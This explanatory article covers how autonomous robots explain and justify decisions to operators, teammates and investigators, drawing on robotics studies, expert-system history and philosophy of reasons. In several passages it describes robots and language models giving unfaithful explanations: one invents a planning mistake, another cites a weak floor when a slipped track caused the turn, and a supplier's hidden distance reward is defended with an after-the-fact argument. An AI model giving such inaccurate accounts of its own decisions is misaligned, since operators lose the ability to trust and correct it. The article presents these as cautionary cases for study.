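# Explaining and Justifying the Decisions of Autonomous Robots to Operators and Teams

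## What it is to explain a robot's decision

An autonomous robot chooses at least some of its own actions, such as which way to drive or when to stop. Explaining one of those decisions means saying why the robot acted as it did. Research on how to do this draws on robotics, artificial intelligence and psychology, and covers household robots, drones and self-driving cars. People who supervise a robot or work next to it must decide, above all, whether to step in and whether to rely on it again, and they base those choices partly on why they think it acted as it did.

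In a hypothetical example, a tracked robot is searching the third floor of an office building damaged by an earthquake. Its operator, the person who supervises it and can intervene, sits in a van outside with a map and a video feed. At a junction, she expects the robot to take the north corridor, the short way to an unsearched room, but it pauses for two seconds and turns east.

The operator wants to know why the robot turned east and not north. A firefighter on the same floor is a teammate, whose task and the robot's depend on each other. He cares more about what it will do next, because he is about to step into the east corridor himself. A bystander, such as an office worker on her way out, may only want to know what the robot is doing. If it turns out weeks later that someone lay injured in the north room, an investigator will ask whether turning east was right. The operator may well ask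 all four questions within a minute, but they need different answers. A map of the planned route helps the firefighter but is of almost no use to the investigator. When automated flight control first came into airliners, pilots likewise wanted to know what it was doing, why, how they had got there and what it would do next.

### Where a decision comes from

Most robots' software is divided into separate parts, and information passes through them in a rough order. Perception turns camera images and laser readings into an estimate of what is around the robot, such as a wall, a gap or perhaps a person. The planner, which chooses what to do next, searches for steps that lead from the estimated situation to the goal. The controller turns the chosen step into motor commands and keeps correcting them as the tracks slip. A safety override monitors a few dangerous conditions and stops or diverts the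 robot if one occurs, whatever the planner has chosen.

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) calls the full cycle "sense-model-plan-act" and contrasts it with reactive designs, which keep no model of the world and map each stimulus to a response. Hybrid designs combine the two, with a fast reactive layer beneath a slower planning layer.

From the van, the turn east looks the same wherever in this chain it started. Perception may have mistaken hanging dust for a wall. The planner may have rated the north floor as unsafe. Or the planner may have chosen north, but a track slipped on rubble, so the controller never completed the turn, or a gas sensor tripped the override.

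In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this difficulty with a TIAGo household robot in a studio apartment. They set up 20 situations that might call for an explanation, most of them failures, with causes spread across the robot's planner and four skills, such as navigation and asking a person for help. In two of them, the robot could not drive itself because someone had enabled its joystick or plugged it into its charger, either of which overrides autonomous navigation. A user who wanted a cup of coffee and didn't get one would not know this. Love and colleagues note that people who have not learned how a robot is built ask general questions ("Why didn't you bring it?") rather than questions about a component, so someone or something has to work out which part the question is about.

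In some newer robots, a single neural network turns camera images into near-final motor commands. Because this processing isn't divided among separate components, there is no obvious place to look for the reason behind a decision, unless the designers train some of the network's units to represent things people can name, such as a nearby cyclist.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Much of the technical work describes a robot's choices in four terms. A state is the robot's situation as its software represents it, such as its position, its battery charge and the condition of the floor. An action is something the robot can do in that state. A reward is a number that the designers assign to outcomes, high for those they want and negative for those they do not. A policy is a rule that gives the robot an action for every state, and a good policy collects a lot of reward over the whole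 run, not just at the next step.

Suppose the designers of the search robot award 20 points for reaching an unsearched room, subtract 1 point per minute of driving, and subtract 100 if the robot falls through the floor. The north corridor takes 3 minutes, and the software estimates a 10% chance of collapse. The east corridor takes 8 minutes and has a sound floor. Going north is worth 0.9 × 20 − 3 − 0.1 × 100 = 5 points on average, and going east is worth 20 − 8 = 12, so the robot goes east. The calculation also answers the operator's question, since it shows that the robot would have gone north if the estimated chance of collapse had been below about 4%.

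The software can give that answer only because it holds an estimate of what would happen in each corridor. Many robots learn a policy by trial and error without any such model, a method known as model-free reinforcement learning. Sakai and Nagai (2021) point out in *Explainable Autonomous Robots* that the policy alone shows only which action goes with which state, and that the only reason it provides for an action is that the action should bring the most reward. Telling the woman in the van that the robot chose east because east scores highest would be true but would not help her.

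### What more autonomy changes

A robot is more autonomous when a person makes fewer of the choices and gives instructions less often. If the operator steers with a joystick, she chooses each turn herself, so the robot has no decision to explain. If she marks a room on the map, the robot chooses the route. If she orders it to search the third floor and report back, it also chooses the order of the rooms and when to turn back for a fresh battery, and it will have made hundreds of choices she never saw by the time it returns.

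A machine can take over gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out, each to a different degree, so a single scale cannot describe its autonomy. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. The search robot's operator no longer drives. Her job is to notice when something is wrong, and a sensible detour that she does not understand looks to her just like a fault.

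### The terms

An explanation, in what follows, is an answer to the question why the robot acted as it did. A justification is an explanation that someone offers to show that the action was right, or at least reasonable, by some standard. "The robot estimated a 10% chance of collapse" explains the turn east. To justify it, somebody also has to defend the estimate and the points: is losing a robot really five times as bad as reaching a room is good, when the room may have a person in it? An explanation can be perfectly accurate and leave the action looking terrible. (For a justification to succeed, its account must be true, its reasons good by a standard the listener accepts, and both open to the listener's checking.)

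A faithful explanation names what actually produced the decision. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, because it can be built afterwards by a separate process. According to Sado and colleagues, such after-the-fact methods need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision.

In the household experiment, Love and colleagues could check whether explanations were faithful because they had arranged the causes themselves. Their method first picks the part of the software responsible and then answers from that part alone. Over 180 trials, its answers named the true cause 97% of the time and contained a false statement 7% of the time. When a single language model read all the robot's logs instead, the figures were 73% and 28%. A third version drew an answer from every part and merged them. It found the true cause nearly as often (92%), but 32% of its answers included something false.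 For the robot on its charger, it correctly gave the charger as the reason but added a planning mistake that had never happened. Three of the authors marked the answers, without knowing which method had produced them, and the experiment tested one robot in one home, so the exact percentages may not carry over. The charger answer is still a useful warning, because a listener who hears a real cause together with an invented one has no way of telling them apart.

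A contrastive question has the form "why this and not that?", where "that" is the alternative the person expected. In an example from Sakai and Nagai, a user asks for a cold fizzy drink and the robot heads for the pantry. When the user asks "Why are you going to the pantry?", he wants to know why the robot isn't going to the refrigerator. If he thinks there is a cold drink in the fridge, telling him that the drinks are in the pantry won't answer his question. One reply they suggest is that his younger brother drank it that morning. Surprise seems to prompt such questions. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) asked people about a kitchen-cleaning robot and found that they wanted explanations in surprising situations.

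People base their expectations of a robot on a mental model, a working idea of its knowledge, goals and next actions. The operator's model of the search robot probably includes "takes the shortest way" but not the floor estimate. People build these models from whatever information they have, including the robot's appearance. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared three domestic robots and found that the more human-like a robot appeared, the more the explanations people expected from it referred to mental capacities. According to the same study, a wrong model of those capacities makes the robot's behaviour harder to predict. Much of an explanation's practical value comes from correcting the model so that the robot's next turn is less surprising.

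### Why a robot is harder to explain than a classifier

Much research on explainable AI deals with classifiers, programs that label an input. If a program labels a patient as having influenza, the explanation is the symptom that counted most, such as joint pain. A doctor can use that explanation, so Sakai and Nagai seem to go too far in holding that such output helps only experts who are debugging the model. They are more convincing when they argue that a classifier's user already knows what the program is doing, having given it the case. A robot's user may have to ask what it is doing, because robots and people share neither a body nor much background knowledge.

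A robot also acts over time. A turn east in minute twelve may depend on a sensor reading from minute four and an order from minute zero, and it determines which rooms the robot can still reach in minute twenty. Because no single input explains the turn, someone has to keep a record and then pick out the few entries that matter from thousands.

Sakai and Nagai observe that rescue teams have little time and limited communication channels, so there may be no room for an explanation at all. In that case it can be better for the robot to choose a plan people would have expected, even a somewhat worse one, so that they don't need to ask about it. The robot also moves through a space that people share. Its decision is already an action, unlike a classifier's wrong label, which does no harm until someone acts on it, so an explanation is too late if it reaches a firefighter after the robot has entered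 his corridor.

### From expert systems to explainable agency

The idea that a program should explain its own decisions is about fifty years old and began with medical advice. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, reasoned from a stored set of if-then rules, using up to several hundred at a time. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command that displayed the rule in use as LISP code. The team saw that doctors could use the same information if it were in English.

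By 1977, a doctor using the program MYCIN could type WHY whenever it asked for information. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays the rule MYCIN is applying: given what it has already established about the organism, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again displays the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW displays the grounds for an earlier finding, and in one case the reply is that the doctor had supplied it himself. The answers came from a record of the rules MYCIN had actually tried, so they were faithful to its reasoning in a way that many later systems cannot match.

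Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, distinguished describing what a program did from justifying it as reasonable by the principles of its field. He worked with a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. In informal trials, medical students and fellows asked it whatever questions occurred to them, and he answered in its place. One asked why the program recommended a temporary dose reduction. The reason was that the patient faced surgery, which can make the body more sensitive to the drug. That fact had guided the people who wrote the program, but the program could run correctly without it, just as a cook can follow a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. An explanation that only cited the program's rules would therefore omit the medical reason. To make justification possible, Swartout had a second program write the first one from medical facts and principles and keep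 a record of how it did so.

Military simulations extended explanation from systems that give advice to systems that act. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes a training game for US Army company commanders in which the player can click on a simulated soldier after a mission and ask what his platoon was doing. A fast layer of software handled the soldiers' reflexes, such as taking cover, and a slower layer broke the commander's orders into tasks. Van Lent and colleagues saw a risk that, as such systems grew more complex, players might feel that their orders made no difference or might blame the software for their own failures.

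Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) later named the general ability in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. They defined explainable agency as the capacity of an autonomous agent to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. They had in mind a robot that carries out a long mission largely alone and is then debriefed. It should be able to describe the alternatives it considered while planning and why it rejected them, report what it did at whatever level of detail the listener wants, and explain any departures from the plan. It should do all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all these requirements. Their paper is a short proposal without experiments, but it suggests testing whether people can predict what the agent will do in a new situation after hearing its explanation,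 rather than only asking whether they liked the explanation.

Their examples include a military robot that drops a high-priority goal to pursue another, and whose commander "may request justification". An accurate log would not be enough for the commander. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, Langley went on to treat justified agency as a separate challenge, related both to explaining and to following a society's norms, its rules about what one ought to do. He offered a hypothesis about exactly how the three fit together and proposed experiments to test it.

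## What people ask a robot, and which answers satisfy them

### How autonomy changes the questions

In *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) describe a project from the mid-2000s in which scientists in Pittsburgh explored Chile's Atacama Desert through a rover they could not see. They observed the project over two years, during which the rover worked at different levels of autonomy. They studied how the scientists reached common ground with the rover, meaning an accurate, shared understanding of its surroundings, plans and actions. The rover gave the scientists none of the nods or small questions ("this one?") that two people working side by side use to build common ground.

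When the rover made few decisions for itself, the scientists mostly lacked context and had trouble working out where it was and what exactly it had done there. As it made more decisions, their trouble shifted to understanding why it had acted, even when they knew what it had done. Stubbs and colleagues studied a single project and did not assign the levels of autonomy at random, so the scientists' growing experience may explain part of the change. The change is still what one would expect, since an operator steering the search robot by joystick doesn't need to ask why it turned, though she may need to ask whether the grey patch on her screen is a wall.

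Users can settle some of these questions before the robot moves. *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008) tested a software stand-in for the robot that commented on a user's plan before the robot carried it out. The stand-in improved people's performance on an exploration task and gave them more accurate mental models of the robot's capabilities. For example, a user who learns during planning that a slope is too steep will not have to ask later why the rover stopped at the bottom.

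People also ask a robot why it did something to find out who was at fault. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, ran an experiment that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, but did not blame the robot any less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous. So an operator who asks "Why east?" may partly be asking whether she marked the map wrongly, and a good answer can show her that she didn't.

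Later findings on autonomy and blame conflict. *Who is responsible?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed the circumstances, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human involved. It also cites a study in which people held a partner more responsible when it seemed to have less agency. This may be partly because a few lines of description do not easily change how autonomous people think a machine is. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), which studied AI systems rather than robots, reports that an attempt to do this failed and the comparison had to be dropped.

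### What people would ask a robot at home

Most research on explaining robots starts from why-questions. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, instead collected whatever people wanted to ask about a robot's behaviour. Each of 100 people recruited online watched four or five of 15 short videos of household robots folding shirts, frying shrimp or feeding a cat, and read two of seven lists of chores that a robot had supposedly done while its owner was out. Participants wrote four questions about each video and list, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that a robot could answer each question. After removing unclear entries and commands phrased as questions, such as "Could you clean the fridge?", Wachowiak and colleagues sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories.

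| What the person wants to know | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| What exactly the robot did, with what and how | 21.4% |
| What else it can do | 12.6% |
| How well the task went | 10.7% |
| Why it did something | 9.8% |
| What state the home is in | 8.1% |
| How long something took, or when it happened | 6.5% |
| How the robot knew something | 6.4% |
| What it understands, feels or likes | 6.2% |
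| What could go wrong, and what it would do then | 6.1% |
| How it reached a decision | 5.4% |
| What it will do next | 4.3% |
| How it works technically | 2.7% |

Ranking the questions by importance changes the order. Participants gave the highest ratings to questions about what could go wrong, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?", which averaged 4.01 after adjustment for differences between people and scenarios. Why-questions came second to last at 3.58, just above questions about the robot's mental state at 3.53.

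People may still care why a robot acts, even though why-questions scored below the top category. The gap was less than half a point, and no category fell below 3.5. The choice of scenarios is a stronger reason for caution. The videos came from public demonstrations in which the robots mostly succeed, and only a few of the texts reported a failure, such as a broken plate. Someone who watches a robot fold a shirt correctly has little reason to ask why it did so.

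*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, an earlier study led by Wachowiak, supports this reading. Its 186 participants watched 16 videos covering seven kinds of situation, including ordinary success, errors and tasks the robot could not do, and said whether and how the robot should communicate. They rated an explanation of why among the two best responses in every kind of situation except ordinary success. Other responses, such as an apology or a request for help, suited fewer kinds of situation. *When, What, and How to Explain?*, a summary of Wachowiak's research, lists errors, inabilities and uncertain decisions among the occasions for explaining. The people Wang and colleagues asked about a kitchen robot also wanted explanations when it surprised them. People seem to want facts and reassurance from a robot that is working normally, and reasons when it doesn't behave as they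 expected.

What people need explained also depends on what they have already seen. Questions about what exactly the robot did made up 36% of those Wachowiak and colleagues collected from the texts, but 16% of those from the videos, where people could see the answer. An operator who returns to a log after an hour is in the same position as someone reading the texts. Such questions were also a larger share of those asked by people with little experience of robots (23%) than by experienced people (16%), though only 24 participants counted as experienced.

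A robot that only logs its actions could not answer why-questions or what-if questions, but the search robot can answer both using the calculation behind its turn.

### Reasons and causes

The psychologist Bertram Malle proposed in *How People Explain Behavior* (1999) that people explain an action differently depending on whether they think it was intentional. They explain an intentional act by the agent's reasons, which are the beliefs and desires the agent had in mind when choosing it. For example, Anna shut the window because she thought it would rain and wanted to keep the carpet dry. They explain an unintentional event by causes that produced it without the agent choosing it. For example, Anna slipped because the step was wet. People sometimes explain an intentional act by where the agent's reasons came from, which Malle calls the causal history of reasons. In Anna's case, this might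 be that a storm ruined her last carpet.

All of these can apply to the search robot's turn. If the planner chose east, the explanation by reasons is that the robot estimated a 10% chance of collapse to the north and had the goal of reaching a room without falling through the floor. The causal history is that its designers set the penalty for a fall at 100 points. If the planner chose north but a track slipped on rubble, the robot did not choose the turn, and the right explanation is its cause, the slip. The safety override is harder to classify. When a gas sensor triggers it, the robot turns without comparing the corridors, which makes the turn more like a reflex, though the designers had reasons for building in the override.

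If a robot turns because its track slipped but tells the operator that it turned because the north floor was unsafe, its explanation is sensible but unfaithful. This is true even if the robot has that floor estimate in memory, because the estimate played no part in the turn. The operator would also draw the wrong lesson and look for another route, when the track may need repair.

To test whether people treat robots this way, De Graaf and Malle's *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) compared the explanations people gave for human and robot behaviour. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, including beliefs and desires, though in somewhat different proportions. They could also explain a robot's behaviour by pointing to its programming. "It was programmed to" is nearly always true of a robot, but it tells the listener little because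 it would have been just as true if the robot had done something else.

A robot's resemblance to a person also modestly affects the explanations people expect from it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three robots: Toyota's HSR, essentially an arm on a mobile base; Nao, a small humanoid; or Nadine, an android that looks like a woman. The three score about 10, 46 and 97 on a 100-point scale of human likeness. Each participant read about the same robot performing ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from it for each. Kopecka and Such classed 64% of the explanations for HSR as referring to mental capacities, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine.

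The correlation with appearance is weak (about 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match), and Kopecka and Such did not correct for the many comparisons they made. Each level had only one robot, so some other feature of Nadine or HSR could also be responsible. The high starting point is more interesting, though it depends partly on the coding. "The fridge was empty" counted as mental because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted as a desire, although neither answer contains a mental word. The figures show that people expect even a very mechanical robot to answer in terms of its situation and its goals. They hardly ever expected it to cite feelings, which came up four times in 1,800 answers.

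The more human-like the robot, the less often people expected it to cite an instruction from its user. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may feel uneasy about a lifelike android or may see it less as a tool to order about. If the finding holds up, the owner of a human-like robot could be slow to realise that the robot was doing what she had told it to.

### Contrast, selection and conversation

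A robot can give the right kind of explanation and still not satisfy its listener. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller reviewed research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another, and argued that builders of AI systems had largely ignored it. He emphasized that everyday explanation is contrastive, selective and social. It is contrastive because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. It is selective because people pick one or two causes out of many, often the unusual ones. It is social because it takes place in conversation, where speakers fit explanations to what the listener already believes. Miller also argued that people find a cause more satisfying than a probability alone.

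The search robot's answer "I turned east to reach an unsearched room" is true, but it doesn't explain why the robot chose east over north, since the north corridor also led to an unsearched room. The weak floor explains the choice. A full account of the turn would include the battery charge, the order of the rooms and several hundred laser readings, and the robot should leave nearly all of it out. What it should include depends on the listener. If the operator has already seen the floor scan, she may need to hear how heavily the robot weighs a fall. If she hasn't, she may ask how the robot knows there is a "10% chance of collapse", so it should present the scan first.

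People often leave the contrast unspoken. Only 28% of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected named an alternative, and in the appearance study only two of the expected explanations mentioned one. These counts are consistent with Miller's claim, which includes implied contrasts, but they mean that a robot often has to guess which alternative its listener has in mind. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a robot asked why it chose an orange for the lunchbox could look at what other fruit was on the table. If the owner had expected a sandwich, though, a true answer about apples would not help.

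Some evidence on selection comes from studies of robots. Users in Wang and colleagues' kitchen study preferred concise explanations that clearly stated the robot's intention. *Influence of different explanation types on robot-related human factors* (2024) compared ways for a robot to explain itself while navigating. People rated explanations based on constraints highly on every measure, and rated apologies poorly. This may be because a constraint, such as a blocked passage, explains why the robot left the expected route and an apology doesn't. But *Who is responsible?* cites work in which people preferred a robot that blamed itself after a mistake to one that blamed them or the team. The two results are compatible, since people may dislike being blamed by a robot and still find an apology a poor substitute for a reason.

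Ratings like these measure whether an answer pleased someone, and a short answer can please by leaving out an awkward cause. Suppose the search robot turned east partly because the floor was weak and partly because its map was out of date. An answer that mentioned only the floor would be concise, contrastive and suited to the operator, but she would go on trusting the map. For an investigator judging whether the turn was right, that omission could be worse than a long, tedious answer.

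### Whether a robot has beliefs to report

One objection to robots explaining their decisions in terms of beliefs and goals, even if people expect them to, is that such explanations mislead. When a colleague says "I saw you come in", the listener can infer, for instance, that the colleague will remember it and will expect to find him still in the room. A robot's person detector may not support these inferences. It may lose track of a firefighter as soon as he steps behind a cabinet, and if he has heard the robot say "I see you", he may step out in front of it. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* uses Thellman and Ziemke's term "perceptual belief problem" for this mismatch between what a robot can perceive or work out and what people think it can.

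Many people also dislike machines that talk this way. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute survey in which 61% of participants thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable. Participants were less decided about chatbots expressing beliefs and preferences, but leaned towards finding it unacceptable. These results may not carry over to robots, since a robot reporting what it believed about the floor is quite different from a chatbot professing affection.

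Despite the objection, "the robot believed the floor was weak" can be a literally accurate description of its software. For that, the robot must store a value that represents the condition of the floor, sensor readings must be able to change that value, and the planner must use it, so that a different value could have produced a different turn. The search robot's 10% estimate meets all three conditions, none of which requires the robot to be conscious of the floor. Some robots, such as the belief-desire-intention robots that Wang and colleagues studied, even have explicit beliefs and goals in their programs.

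The same test rules out many explanations that refer to mental states. A policy learned by trial and error may contain no separate value for the floor, only a tendency to turn away from certain kinds of images. In that case, "it believed the floor was weak" is an explanation made up afterwards. The household dataset includes the question "Did you enjoy the task?", and for most robots the only honest answer is "I have nothing like enjoyment". A designer could name a variable "joy" and have the robot report it, but the name would not give the variable the role that joy has in a person.

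Removing mental words such as "believed" from a robot's explanation does not always make it safer. "The floor was weak" sounds more mechanical than "I believed the floor was weak", but it presents an estimate as a fact, so the operator gets no warning that the robot could be wrong. "The floor scan gave a 10% chance of collapse" is better than either because it conveys the uncertainty, gives the operator something to check, and does not suggest that the robot knows anything else about floors.

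The reply therefore holds for some robots and some words, and the builder has to check which. A variable called "person detected" may respond to any warm, upright object. If a boiler triggers it, the explanation "I thought there was a person" reports the label correctly but misleads the operator about what the robot can tell apart.

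## What makes an explanation a justification

### Reasons that move and reasons that favour

The word "reason" has two meanings that matter for justification. A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent acted on. A normative reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acted on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it and may also have been her motivating reason. If she introduced it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company instead, reducing obesity is still a normative reason for the tax, but it wasn't her motivating reason.

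Many philosophers add explanatory reasons, which explain an act but need not favour it or have guided the agent. Othello kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the killing, but nothing favours the killing. Similarly, if the search robot mistakes hanging dust for a wall across the north corridor, its planner acts on the supposed wall, and the false detection explains the turn east but doesn't favour it.

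The robot can also give a true explanation of a bad choice. Suppose its microphone picks up tapping from the north room, but its designers gave every unsearched room the same 20 points. The robot compares 5 points for north with 12 for east and turns east. It can report all this accurately, but the choice is still bad because someone is probably alive in the north room and the tapping didn't affect the score. If the designers had made a room with tapping worth 28 points, the robot would have gone north.

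In the reverse case, someone gives a good argument for a choice that the robot made on other grounds. Suppose the robot's supplier earns money for every metre of corridor mapped, and has added a reward for distance so large that the robot always takes the longer way. The robot turns east because that way is longer. The north floor is in fact weak, and the supplier's spokesman correctly argues that this is a good reason to turn east. But the robot would have turned east even if the north floor had been solid, and at the next junction, where the longer corridor has the weak floor, it will drive onto it.

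### The conditions, tested on cases

The mapping robot example shows why an operator needs a faithful account. She has to decide whether to rely on the robot at the next junction, and a good argument that played no part in its choice doesn't help her decide. *Justifiability and AI* takes the opposite view, arguing that effective explanations require motivating reasons, which they cannot provide, while effective justifications need only normative reasons, which they can. It concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

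Whether that is right depends on what needs justifying. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes justifying an action from justifying the agent who performed it. The weak floor is enough to justify the turn east, whatever the robot's goal was. Justifying reliance on the robot requires either a faithful account of how it chooses or good evidence that it chooses well at many different junctions. A long test record might supply that evidence without any explanation, so the conclusion of *Justifiability and AI* is plausible for well-tested systems. It fails if all anyone has is a good argument for one turn.

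A faithful account may still give a reason the listener thinks is poor. If the robot reports that it turned east to protect itself, the manager who pays for the robots may be satisfied, but the firefighter may reply that the team sent a robot because it could accept losing one. Listeners may also hold a robot to different standards from a person. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) compared moral judgments about human and robot agents in two online experiments with 316 participants. They found that people expected a robot more strongly than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many. A reason that would excuse a human rescuer for holding back might therefore not excuse a robot.

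Whether a listener's acceptance should matter at all is debatable. Acceptance seems necessary for a justification to succeed with a particular person, since a robot that cites a standard its listener rejects gives him no reason to change his mind, even if the standard is correct. But acceptance doesn't show that the robot's act was right, because a manager who cared more about equipment than lives would accept a terrible justification. A listener can also accept every norm the robot cites and disagree only about which should have taken priority.

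Philosophers disagree more sharply about facts that the agent did not know. Suppose engineers inspect the building a week later and find that the north floor would have held. The robot's 10% estimate may still have been a good one, since nine out of ten such floors do hold. Was the turn justified? In an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson, flipping a light switch will badly burn a neighbour through an unforeseeable coincidence. Objectivists hold that only the facts matter, so you ought not to flip it. Perspectivists hold that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if you know it, could know it, or reasonably believe it.

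Objectivists can still avoid blaming the person who flips the switch. J. L. Austin distinguished a justification, which aims to show that the act was right, from an excuse, which admits that it was wrong but pleads something like ignorance or mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to a host who unknowingly serves his guests a poisoned cake. An objectivist would say that he has an excuse, while a perspectivist might say that he was justified. The distinction matters to an investigator because if she accepts that the robot's turn was right, she has no need to change anything, but if she merely excuses it, she may want a better floor scanner.

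The perspectivist standard seems fairer for a robot, since no robot can act on facts that its sensors cannot reach. But the standard should include facts the robot could easily have discovered. Suppose a closer scan would have shown whether the floor was sound, but taken one minute and used up 1 point. There was a 90% chance that the floor was sound and the robot would have gone north for 20 − 3 − 1 = 16 points, and a 10% chance that it was unsound and the robot would have gone east for 20 − 8 − 1 = 11. Scanning first would have averaged 15.5 points, against 12 for turning east at once. If the robot could have scanned but did not, it cannot fully justify its turn by citing the 10% chance that the floor was unsound. It also cannot do so if the maintenance log had already listed the scanner as faulty, because then it had no good grounds for believing the estimate.

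Comparing east only with north also leaves out the robot's other options. For example, if waiting for the operator's advice was clearly the best option, showing that east was better than north does not justify going east. A robot cannot discuss every alternative, but it should at least address the ones its listener had in mind. Ideally, it would also mention an obvious one that the listener had missed.

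Another open question is how good an action must be to be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that doing less than the best often seems acceptable, for instance when an alternative is good enough. The question is easier when two actions are equally good. If the east and north corridors are equally safe and quick, "either would have done" fully justifies going east, though it hardly explains why the robot went east rather than north.

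Even if a robot meets all these conditions, its listener may have no way to check what it says. In the earlier household experiment, a listener could not tell the real charger problem from the invented planning mistake. Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, argue that an explanation succeeds when robot and user agree that it is plausible. This has some appeal as an account of how people come to understand a robot, because every explanation leaves things out. But the supplier's story about floors is plausible too. Papagni and Koeszegi recognise that an explanation can sound logical and rest on false premises, so they add an "examination phase" in which the user can question the explanation and look for errors.

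Some claims are much easier to check than others. Papagni and Koeszegi describe a care robot that advises an elderly person to rest because it has measured a fast pulse and heavy breathing, and she can take her own pulse to check. The firefighter can't inspect a floor scan from the stairwell, but the operator can open it in the van, and a data recorder may let an investigator do so months later. A good decision seems to remain good even if the log is destroyed and nobody can check it, but other people then have little reason to believe it was good.

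People may also be offered a way to check a decision and not use it. Papagni and Koeszegi report a study in which participants used a virtual learning assistant seven times. Trust recovered faster after a wrong recommendation when the assistant provided an explanation, even though participants did not always open the explanations. Their interviews and comments suggested that having explanations available made the system seem more transparent. If so, a "Why?" button could make people trust a robot somewhat more even when the explanation it opens is false.

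### Whether a robot can justify anything

A person who justifies a decision usually also answers for it. She can take the blame, apologise, or lose her job. If justifying an act requires answering for it, only people can justify acts. The search robot merely reports that it estimated a 10% chance of collapse and that it deducts 100 points for a fall. Its designers must answer for the size of that penalty, and the operator for sending it to the third floor. Swartout's drug-dosing program fits this view, since the medical reasons for its advice guided its programmers but were missing from the program.

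The philosophy of action provides another argument for the same conclusion. On an influential view, an agent acts for a reason only if it takes something to count in favour of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Warren Quinn, in which someone turns on a radio simply because he is disposed to, and sees nothing in favour of doing so. He does not seem to be acting for a reason. A robot that picks whichever action has the highest number may be like him. If so, reasons would explain why it turned, but it would have no motivating reason and nothing of its own to defend.

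Critics of this view point out that animals and young children may act for reasons without being able to think of their actions as good. Someone who believes robots can justify their actions could make a similar argument. The search robot's floor estimate affected its choice, and letting a consideration affect a choice is at least part of how a person weighs a reason. Langley's idea of justified agency sets a similarly modest standard, requiring only that a system follow society's norms and explain its actions in terms of them.

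People already blame robots, which might suggest that they also expect robots to defend themselves. This blame is weak evidence about what robots can do, because people also get angry at printers without expecting them to answer. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that both Japanese and US participants assigned more blame to robots that failed to intervene in moral dilemmas. The two groups differed somewhat in how they treated robots as moral agents and in the norms they imposed on them.

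In practice, the two views are closer than they first appear. Someone who thinks that robots can justify their actions still has to ask the designers why a fall carries a 100-point penalty, and someone who thinks that only people can do so still needs the robot's report, because the designers weren't at the junction. The views conflict if a company claims that its robot has justified itself and that the matter is therefore closed. Here the view that only people can justify is more convincing, because the people who built the robot still have to defend the reason it gives, even if that reason is good.

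### What a justification adds for the listener

In *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, Malle and Phillips report three experiments, with 3,596 participants in all, that tested whether robots gain anything by justifying themselves after they violate a norm. They start from the premise that norms often conflict, so a robot sometimes has to violate one norm to uphold another, and at least some people will disapprove whichever it chooses. They use "justification" for an account that tells people both why the robot acted and which norms and values the action upheld. For the search robot, a plain explanation would be "I turned east because the north floor might have collapsed." A justification might add that a robot falling through the floor could injure people below.

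Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than plain explanations did, even when participants morally disagreed with what the robot had done. Malle and Phillips conclude that people blame the robot for violating a particular norm while also crediting it with a general ability to make trustworthy decisions.

The finding complicates the condition that a listener must accept the robot's norms. Someone who thinks the robot should have gone north may still be reassured that it considered people's safety, even if it gave that norm too much weight. Recognising the norm as a serious one may be enough for the listener to trust the robot, even if it is not enough for them to agree with its decision.

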